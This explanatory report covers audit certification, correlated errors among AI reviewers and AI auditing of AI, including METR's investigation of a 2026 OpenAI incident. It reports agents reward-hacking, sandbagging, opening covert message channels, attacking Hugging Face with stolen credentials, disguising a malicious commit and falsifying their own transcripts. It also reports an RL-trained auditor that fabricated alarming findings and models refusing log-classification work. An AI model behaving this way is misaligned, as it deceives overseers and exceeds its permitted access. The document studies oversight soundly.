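Smart-contract projects buy audits partly because their systems are risky. A company may also buy a certificate because it has something to hide. Edelman (2009) tested this possibility in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* using privacy seals, which websites paid to display as a sign that they handled personal data properly. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

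Edelman compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail sent to it, and installed the software that sites offered to check for spyware. By these tests, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups and so had more ways to fail the tests.

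TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Those changes may have been real improvements, since Edelman did not measure how the sites behaved before they applied. TRUSTe's rules also allowed some of what SiteAdvisor penalised, such as sending a lot of email. Only 50 of the certified sites failed the tests. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

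The enforcement record is harder to defend. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and that it concluded none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of those certified in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that less reputable companies could then buy the seal before the public caught on.

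A competing seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants in more detail. Of its 287 sites in the data, 3 were untrustworthy (about 1%), though a sample this small could have produced that rate by chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued just 631 certificates when it stopped accepting applications. The stricter seal failed commercially, perhaps because websites had little to gain from a harder test if visitors couldn't tell the two seals apart.

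An audit fee deters sellers of flawed products only if they expect to fail. When the check is lax, they expect to pass, and the label may be worth more to them than to a company that already has a good reputation. This complicates the earlier calculation, in which the fee kept most flawed products away.

### Suing the assessor

TRUSTe told the public in its terms not to rely on its certificates. In several payment-card industry cases, courts have had to decide how far similar wording protects a security assessor whose client suffers a breach. Companies that process card payments must meet the industry's security standard, and they hire an approved assessor to confirm that they do.

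Trustwave assessed Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, and reported in April 2008 that it complied with the card industry's security standard. Hackers had already entered Heartland's office network in December 2007. They reached its payment network by May 2008 and stole more than 88 million card numbers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach*, Visa later found eight violations of the standard at Heartland, despite Trustwave's clean reports. Two insurers paid Heartland $30 million and tried to recover it from Trustwave, which replied that an assessment "in no way guarantees" that a company cannot be breached.

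The dispute shows how much an audit depends on what the audited company chooses to include. Trustwave had not scanned the payroll program that the hackers got in through, because Heartland's office network was supposed to be separate from its payment network. Under the card industry's rules, the company being scanned is ultimately responsible for deciding what the scan covers. The insurers' expert argued that Trustwave should have spotted the connection between the networks anyway. Trustwave argued that a scan might have missed the flaw. An internal Trustwave email suggests that Heartland had mentioned a weakness in the program but not that someone had already exploited it.

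One of the contracts limited Trustwave's liability to gross negligence and to the fees Heartland had paid, but it also promised compensation for certain claims by third parties. In March 2024, more than fifteen years after the breach, a Delaware judge found it unclear how those clauses applied together and refused to decide the case for either side without a trial.

Disclaimers protected Trustwave better in a case about Euronet, another payment company. JD Supra reports that in May 2016 a Delaware judge dismissed an insurer's claim that Trustwave had implicitly guaranteed the accuracy of its work, partly because the contracts excluded such guarantees. *Trustwave Must Face Some Insurer Claims Over Data Breach* (Salvatore, 2016) reports that other claims went ahead.

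Parties with no contract with the assessor have also tried to sue. In March 2014, two banks sued Trustwave and the retailer Target over the theft of Target customers' data, accusing Trustwave of failing to protect Target's systems, SecurityWeek reported. *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave* (Larose, 2014) reports that both banks withdrew the suit within days because of an erroneous allegation against Trustwave.

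None of these rulings or withdrawals settled whether Trustwave had done its work badly. Lawsuits also cannot show how many breaches card assessments prevent, because a prevented breach does not lead to a lawsuit. They do show that holding an assessor liable can be slow and uncertain.

### If audits become nearly free

If the average smart contract audit, priced at tens of thousands of dollars, did little to prevent hacks, replacing it with a cheap AI scan may not lose much protection. The scan could even do better, because it can run again after every change. The study's data end in January 2025, before vendors began selling their current security tools, so they provide little evidence of how many flaws those tools catch.

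The greater danger is that cheap scans will replace the checks that seem to work. Use of leading auditors fell after ChatGPT's release, when models were far weaker than today's. A team that stops paying for a leading auditor because its own AI finds nothing may take on more risk without knowing it. Teams may keep offering bounties for longer, because they can pay only when someone finds a flaw their AI missed.

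Reputation may also put less pressure on a vendor than on an audit firm. Suppose a vendor's AI scans 10,000 products a year and 4% later suffer a breach. Customers would hear of 400 breaches, but could not tell from any one of them whether the AI missed a flaw it should have caught or the attacker was unusually good. They would need to compare the vendor's breach rate with that of a rival whose customers faced similar risks, and the smart-contract study shows how hard a fair comparison is.

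Cheaper checking could help a strict certificate such as BBBOnLine's survive, since that program was slow partly because people had to examine each applicant. It would not have fixed TRUSTe, which received thousands of complaints from the public for free and found no reason to make any member change its practices.

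## Does an AI auditor miss the same faults as the AI it checks?

If the same model writes the code and audits it, whatever led it to make a mistake may also keep it from noticing the mistake. This kind of common-cause miss can happen even when the vendor has good motives, or when an outside firm does the audit using the vendor's model.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) borrows a way to measure the problem from reliability engineering, which calculates how often a machine and its backup will fail together.

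### How much a second look adds

Let pA be the chance that the author misses a given fault, and pB the chance that the auditor misses it. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss the fault is then:

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The share of faults that both an AI and its AI auditor miss is the share they would both miss by coincidence, plus the share added by the correlation (ρ) between their misses. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, they miss 1% in common. If ρ is 0.44, they miss about 5% in common.

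An audit can only help with the 10% of faults the author missed. The table shows what share of those the auditor catches.

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that both miss | Share of the author's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.89 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

An auditor that catches 90% of faults overall catches only half of the faults missed by the AI it checks if the correlation between their misses is 0.44.

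Better models do not automatically fix this. When author and auditor have the same miss rate p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the auditor catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the faults the author missed. If p falls from 10% to 1% and ρ stays at 0.44, the software has far fewer faults, but the audit still catches only 55% of them.

An auditor can miss the same faults as the author even when the two share nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, each written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

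Why reviewers miss the same faults matters to a customer deciding whether to scan again. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and about 5% of all faults are missed by both. If they share a model that can't detect certain faults, further scans with that model hardly help, and 4.6% of faults remain after nine reviews. If the faults are just hard to find, each new review finds some of them, and only 0.9% remain after nine. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Data on two reviewers fit both explanations equally well, so an experiment needs at least three reviewers to distinguish between the explanations.

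### Computed chances of finding and reporting a fault

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an imaginary AI agent that checks a company's invoices. To calculate how likely an audit is to find and report a fault that the agent missed, they multiply the chance of finding the fault by the chance of reporting it, as in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality.

They assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a common cause when the auditor and agent use the same model family. Under these assumptions, an auditor from the same family catches 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, and that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90%.

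| Who audits | Finds | Reports | Finds and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family | 9.9% | 60% | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 9.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models, fixed rules and attested records | 86–100% | 60% | 52–60% |
| Outside firm, different models, fixed rules and attested records | 86–100% | 90% | 77–90% |

"Attested records" here means logs that nobody could have altered or invented without detection, not signed opinions. They matter because some faults leave no other trace. If an operator can rewrite the log to hide such a fault, an internal team that relies on the log cannot find it, whichever model the team uses.

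These percentages are calculated from inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose themselves, not measured, and they warn against quoting them as detection rates for any real system. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the common-cause share varies between 80% and 95% and the internal team's reporting rate between 40% and 80%. The 77% falls to 46% if the combination of models and fixed rules does no better than different models alone at spotting hidden instructions that mislead the agent. The calculation leaves out anything human auditors find by their own testing.

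The second and third rows show that, on these assumptions, a company gains far more by giving its own team different tools and trustworthy records than by hiring an outside firm that uses the same model. How far this holds in practice depends mainly on whether the true common-cause share is anywhere near 90%.

### Nine judges worth two

An obvious remedy is to ask several models. If n reviewers have the same average correlation ρ between their misses, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

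n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of reviewers, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent reviewers approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between reviewers. At a correlation of 0.44, even a thousand reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander got their 0.44 by rounding 2.18 to two.

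All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on less than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli used ambiguous sentences on purpose, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two AI answers.

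More accurate models seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three vendors, on 400 such choices. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in multiple-choice tests. According to Kohli, that study covered more than 350 models, and on some tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

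Changing vendors made little difference. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different vendors and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Capability mattered much more, since the correlation between a leading model and a small, freely downloadable one was only 0.07.

Weak reviewers make a panel more independent but also add more errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but the three models from different vendors were right 93.3% of the time by themselves.

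### Models reviewing their own code

Choosing between two answers is a much narrower task than searching a program for flaws, so experiments on code are better evidence about audits. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and returned a final version of each. The researchers used hidden tests to check which programs worked.

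| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its own failed drafts, whereas Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption about a shared model family implies about 10%. Their assumption looks too pessimistic for ordinary bugs. Some repairs may be due more to luck than to review, because a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds anyway. Contest problems also state exactly what the program should do, but many security flaws involve unwritten requirements, such as who should be allowed to see a record.

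Claude repaired only 3 of its own 10 failures, and GPT-5.5 repaired no more of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already checked its first drafts more thoroughly, since it took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. If so, self-review adds least for the models that write the best code, because they have already found the faults they can find.

The reviewer's ability mattered at least as much as its independence. GPT-5.5 came from a different vendor but still made Claude's programs worse by rewriting 13 that had worked. The experiment made such rewrites more likely because reviewers had to return a complete program and could not just report that they had found nothing. In an audit, those 13 rewrites would be false alarms that did damage only if someone applied the proposed fix.

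*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares which faults different reviewers find. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini models, and Claude itself in fresh sessions that did not show how it had written the work.

One Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review found 8 more, for a total of 64 (42.7%). Using GPT-5.4 for the second review instead added 29, for a total of 85 (56.7%). But GPT-5.4 was more likely to miss the errors that Claude had missed. It found only 31% of those, compared with 63% of the errors Claude had found.

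GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer in that comparison and found 64 errors on its own. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. So Song cannot say how much of the gain came from using a different model rather than a better one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

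On code alone, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40% against 37%), but a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error (36% against 47%). Some of its false flags came from gaps in its knowledge. Across all the outside reviewers, about 9% of false flags seemed to have this cause, and in most of those, a real tool or feature was flagged as non-existent.

The experiment has three limitations. Claude planted the errors on instruction, so they may not be mistakes it would make unknowingly. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, but the program that matched findings to errors compared keywords with Korean text, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Song also could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the original outputs.

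Two Claude reviews shared 52% of their findings on average, while a Claude review and one by another vendor's model shared 37–46%. Hossain and colleagues found that different models from one vendor overlapped about as much as models from different vendors. Together, these results suggest that a customer gains more from changing the model than from changing the company. But neither experiment tested a vendor's newer or stronger model auditing code written by an older one, which is the arrangement that matters most for same-vendor review.

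### Do models go easy on their own work?

A model may also detect a fault in its own code but rate it as less serious than it is. In DeAngelo's terms, this is a failure to report rather than to discover. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families and their relatives. The models rated their own code changes as more correct and less risky, and approved more of the insecure ones. The effect on approvals was strongest when the change appeared earlier in the same conversation as the model's own work.

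Such results are easy to overstate, because a model may be right to prefer its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its work against a much weaker model's could choose its own every time without any bias.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) added neutral judges to separate a model's preference for its own programs from a preference that other models share. Claude Haiku, a small Claude model, chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75% of the time without knowing who had written each one. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's program 63% and 64% of the time, so only about 11 or 12 points of Claude's preference are specific to Claude.

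Much of the rest came from a preference for documented programs. When only one of two programs had a written description of what it did, Claude chose that program 84% of the time if Claude had written one of the two, and 76% if it had written neither. DeepSeek writes terse code and preferred the other model's program in every pairing. After the researchers made the programs uniform in style, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own.

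A label alone may not produce the bias either. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had four AI models score plans for defending computer networks and swapped the names of the models credited with writing them. Across 108 comparisons, a model's score did not change on average when it saw its own name on a plan.

A vendor can cheaply reduce this kind of leniency by running the check in a new session and hiding who wrote the code. This probably won't help the model find different faults. In Song's experiment, Claude's reviews in new sessions had a 60% overlap with its reviews in the original conversation, about the same as the overlap between repeated reviews under the same conditions.

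### AI auditors reading agents' logs

AI models now also carry out long tasks by themselves, so an auditor may need to examine what they did as well as what they built. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested whether models can audit agents' actions from their logs. They used logs that METR had collected and people had labelled for misbehaviour. The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested before, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

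The AI auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it hides how capable it is. In one log, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that marked its work so that every submission would pass, and every auditor caught it. At a false-flag rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. But researchers had produced most of the sandbagging artificially, by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. Agents that sandbag without being told to may be harder to catch.

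A false-flag rate of 5% is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 logs, 1% of them contain misbehaviour, and the auditor catches 80% of those. The auditor flags 800 bad logs and 4,950 good ones, so 86% of its flags are wrong. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises the study as showing 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a lower share of false alarms, but people would still have to read every flagged log to find the real misbehaviour.

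Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where nearly every case must be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all logs. Anyone who knows that it flags 80% of bad logs and 5% of good ones can subtract 5% from 5.75% and divide the remaining 0.75% by 0.75, the difference between the two rates. This gives the correct share of bad logs, 1%. However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. If the true rate were 5.5%, the same 5,750 flags would mean that only about 0.3% of logs were bad.

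Nobody yet knows whether a model is more lenient towards logs from the same company's agents. Hall and Thompson say they have only begun to study this. When METR's investigators examined the OpenAI incident, they noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log it was reading. This could be a bias toward a related model or a tendency to accept whatever text it reads.

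Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An auditor that relies on a vendor's model needs to know before the audit starts that the model will do the work.

Training can also lead an AI auditor to overstate its findings, much as a commercial motive could. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When they rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings looked, or just for identifying the planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

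Results were better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. Models with nothing hidden in them also had to be included, because otherwise the auditors raised too many false alarms.

### Checks that do not share a model's blind spots

Running the code is the simplest way to avoid relying on a model's assessment. If a test attack gets into the system, the flaw exists, even if the model that wrote the code missed it. Google's CodeMender and similar products already use working attacks to confirm their findings.

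The result still needs a reliable check. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, describes an AI agent that seemed to have broken into a server and read its password file. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, the agent was actually reading the password file on its own machine. A tester can prevent such false positives by placing a random secret on the target and counting a break-in only if the agent returns the secret.

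Running attacks is better at removing false flags than at reducing misses. A failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail, and the model can only run attacks it generates. Some automated tools avoid this limit by feeding a program millions of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. They can find faults that no model or person predicted, but they miss faults that don't cause a crash, such as showing a patient's records to the wrong doctor.

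Fixed-rule checks are programs that apply the same written test every time, such as confirming that an invoice matches an order. They share no training data with the model they check. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore assume that adding them to models from different vendors cuts the common-cause share of misses from 46% to 5%. The 46% is the highest share that the panel of nine judges would support for different vendors' models alone, and the 5% is the top of the range that an engineering safety standard expects for deliberately different electronic systems.

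Fixed rules also have blind spots, but different ones from the AI's. A rule that reads its data through the same faulty connection as the AI will get the same wrong data. A rule also checks only what its author thought to check. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored web pages for changes and found 298 that had changed. Of these, 294 were exactly as long as before, so a rule that compared only lengths would have missed them.

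A mathematical proof shows that a program satisfies a written requirement on every possible input, not just the ones someone tested, provided the proof's assumptions hold. An AI can write the proof without having to be trusted, because a small, separate program checks each step. If the AI overlooked a flaw that violates the requirement, it can't produce a proof that passes this check.

The requirement itself can still be incomplete. Suppose a hospital's software must keep doctors from seeing the records of other doctors' patients, and an AI proves that the main records page does this. If the requirement doesn't mention the page for exporting records, data can still leak through that page even though the proof is correct. When the same model writes the program, the requirement and the proof, it may miss the export page in all three. Someone who knows how the hospital uses the software has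 to read the requirement, which is usually much shorter than the code.

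## Can an outside auditor stay independent while relying on the vendor's model, access and money?

An outside firm that audits a vendor with the vendor's own AI takes on that model's blind spots. It also depends on the vendor for records, time with staff and sometimes money. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because METR described in detail what it needed from OpenAI and what worried it.

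### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program and a specific flaw to exploit, and an automated scorer marks the result. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given an impossible task often looked for a way to cheat.

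According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages. They posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that did most of this as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on this prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

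### What METR needed from OpenAI

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and the extra visits changed what they found.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave METR about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, METR tested how complete the set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the set for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

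OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 more transcripts, which it had found with a simpler and broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR believes the agents in this larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. METR learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this kind. A report based on the first 285 transcripts would probably have left out the falsification.

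METR also needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI at first let it process 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third, which lasted two days. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each (METR says only that they often ran to many millions), a model would need 2.7 hours to read them all once at the original limit. METR ran twelve such searches, each for a different kind of behaviour, which would have taken more than 32 hours at the original limit but just over three at the final one.

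METR used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It also needed OpenAI to switch off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from handling material about cyberattacks.

OpenAI limited METR's access. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Agents had been using similar message boards since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. METR acknowledges both but could not investigate them.

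### Checking the AI that did the analysis

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by topic. METR was therefore using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI, and some of the agents under investigation ran on that same model. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught one.

METR checked the work in several ways:

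- Its staff read selected passages of the transcripts and many of the messages themselves.
- They repeated the tracing test on the final set of transcripts. Sol found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the likely author of six more.
- Sol had to estimate when each action took place. METR hid about 139,000 known times and compared them with the estimates, which were typically about 12 seconds off. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a further test.
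- In at least one case, METR had another Sol agent review the first one's account.

These checks are good evidence that the records were nearly complete and the timeline roughly right. They are weaker evidence that Sol described the agents' conduct fairly. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as routine diagnostics. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The second Sol agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

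Sol also made plainer mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR caught these errors, some only after a while, and expects that others remain. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in the time they had.

A model from another company would have been a better second reader, but OpenAI would have had to let its agents' raw reasoning pass through a competitor's servers. A freely downloadable model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem, though it might be less capable. METR says the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. Hall and Thompson think using models to oversee other models is probably unavoidable.

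### How dependence could soften a finding

Fees are the most familiar problem, and METR avoided them by taking no payment from OpenAI. The free credits are a weaker temptation than a fee, because METR could not keep what it did not use. But credits limit how much an auditor can examine, so a vendor that dislikes where an investigation is heading could let them run out before there are findings to dispute.

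Future access is harder to replace than money. DeAngelo's remedy for dependence is to have many other clients, which is hardly possible when so few companies build the strongest models. An evaluator that works with four AI companies loses a quarter of the companies it evaluates if one stops inviting it.

METR acknowledges this pressure in a footnote. It says it knew its report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers cannot tell which of those changes softened the report rather than making it more accurate.

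METR was concerned that a harsh report could lead companies to shut out every evaluator, not just METR, and that the public would then learn less about the next incident. An auditor with no financial interest could soften a report for that reason, so rules about money would not solve the problem. A company that had to admit auditors would have less of this power over them.

The vendor's model can soften a finding without anyone intending it, as Sol's account of the malicious code change shows. The vendor may also be able to see the questions the auditor asks the model, which can reveal the auditor's thinking. METR began its first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent METR the file the next morning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misused the draft, but an auditor that suspected its client of deception would want to keep its notes elsewhere.

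Auditors who used to work for the vendor know which records exist and whom to ask, but they may find it hard to criticise old colleagues. Auditors who hope to work there may also find it hard to criticise the company. The vendor can benefit from this without offering anyone a job, as long as auditors know it pays well and is hiring.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

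| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Gaps between jobs at vendor and auditor, varied sources of income, published terms |
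| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Stricter financial disclosure, and payment from someone other than the auditee |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Several separately chosen teams that share no dependencies, probably with government involvement |

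At level 1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Level 3 should catch most concealment, and level 4 should catch a company that is determined to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027 if investment began soon.

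METR's investigation does not fit neatly into any level. METR took no fee from the company it investigated, which the scale requires only from level 3 up, and it read records of the agents' reasoning that OpenAI said were unredacted. But it spent six days on site examining one incident, so it could conclude much less about the company as a whole than a level 2 auditor could. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a sound conclusion about one part of a company as a conclusion about all of it.

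The cost estimates also show why free credits matter. In six days, METR used credits worth about as much as an entire level 1 audit might cost. Simple scans have become cheap, but reconstructing what 1,200 agents did over several days is still expensive, and an evaluator that refused the vendor's credits would need other funding.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards that apply more generally:

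- Auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People should have to wait before moving between a vendor and an auditor, in either direction.
- Auditors should work in secure environments where the auditee can't watch or influence their tests.
- If a company withholds access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

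The last safeguard would help an auditor during an audit, but not one that the company never invites back.

The paper offers less protection against dependence on the vendor's model. It even suggests that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for auditors to see directly. If the vendor's model did this, auditors would depend on it more than METR did, because METR could read the original transcripts. Only level 4, which uses separate teams with no shared dependencies, seems to rule out every team relying on the same vendor's model.

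### The evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such evaluators credible. More than 100 people signed this open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that would do the evaluating. The letter does not accuse any company of denying evaluators access or resources, but it asks for considerably more of both than METR had in August. It has five conditions:

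- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.
- Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy or trade secrets.
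- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding they can count on even after publishing them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's right to redact was broader than the third condition would allow. It could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning over 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

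The first condition could also rule out firms such as Deloitte and PwC as embedded evaluators of Anthropic, because they do other business with it. But a flat fee from the vendor would be acceptable if it did not depend on the findings. None of the five conditions covers whose AI does the analysis, so an evaluator could meet them all while using the vendor's model for everything.

### AEF-1 and its critic

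The signatories cite a standard called AEF-1 as a practical example of such conditions. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. METR and Transluce have both used AEF-1 in published evaluations.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several rules on evaluator independence. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake the company's competitors own in the evaluator. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

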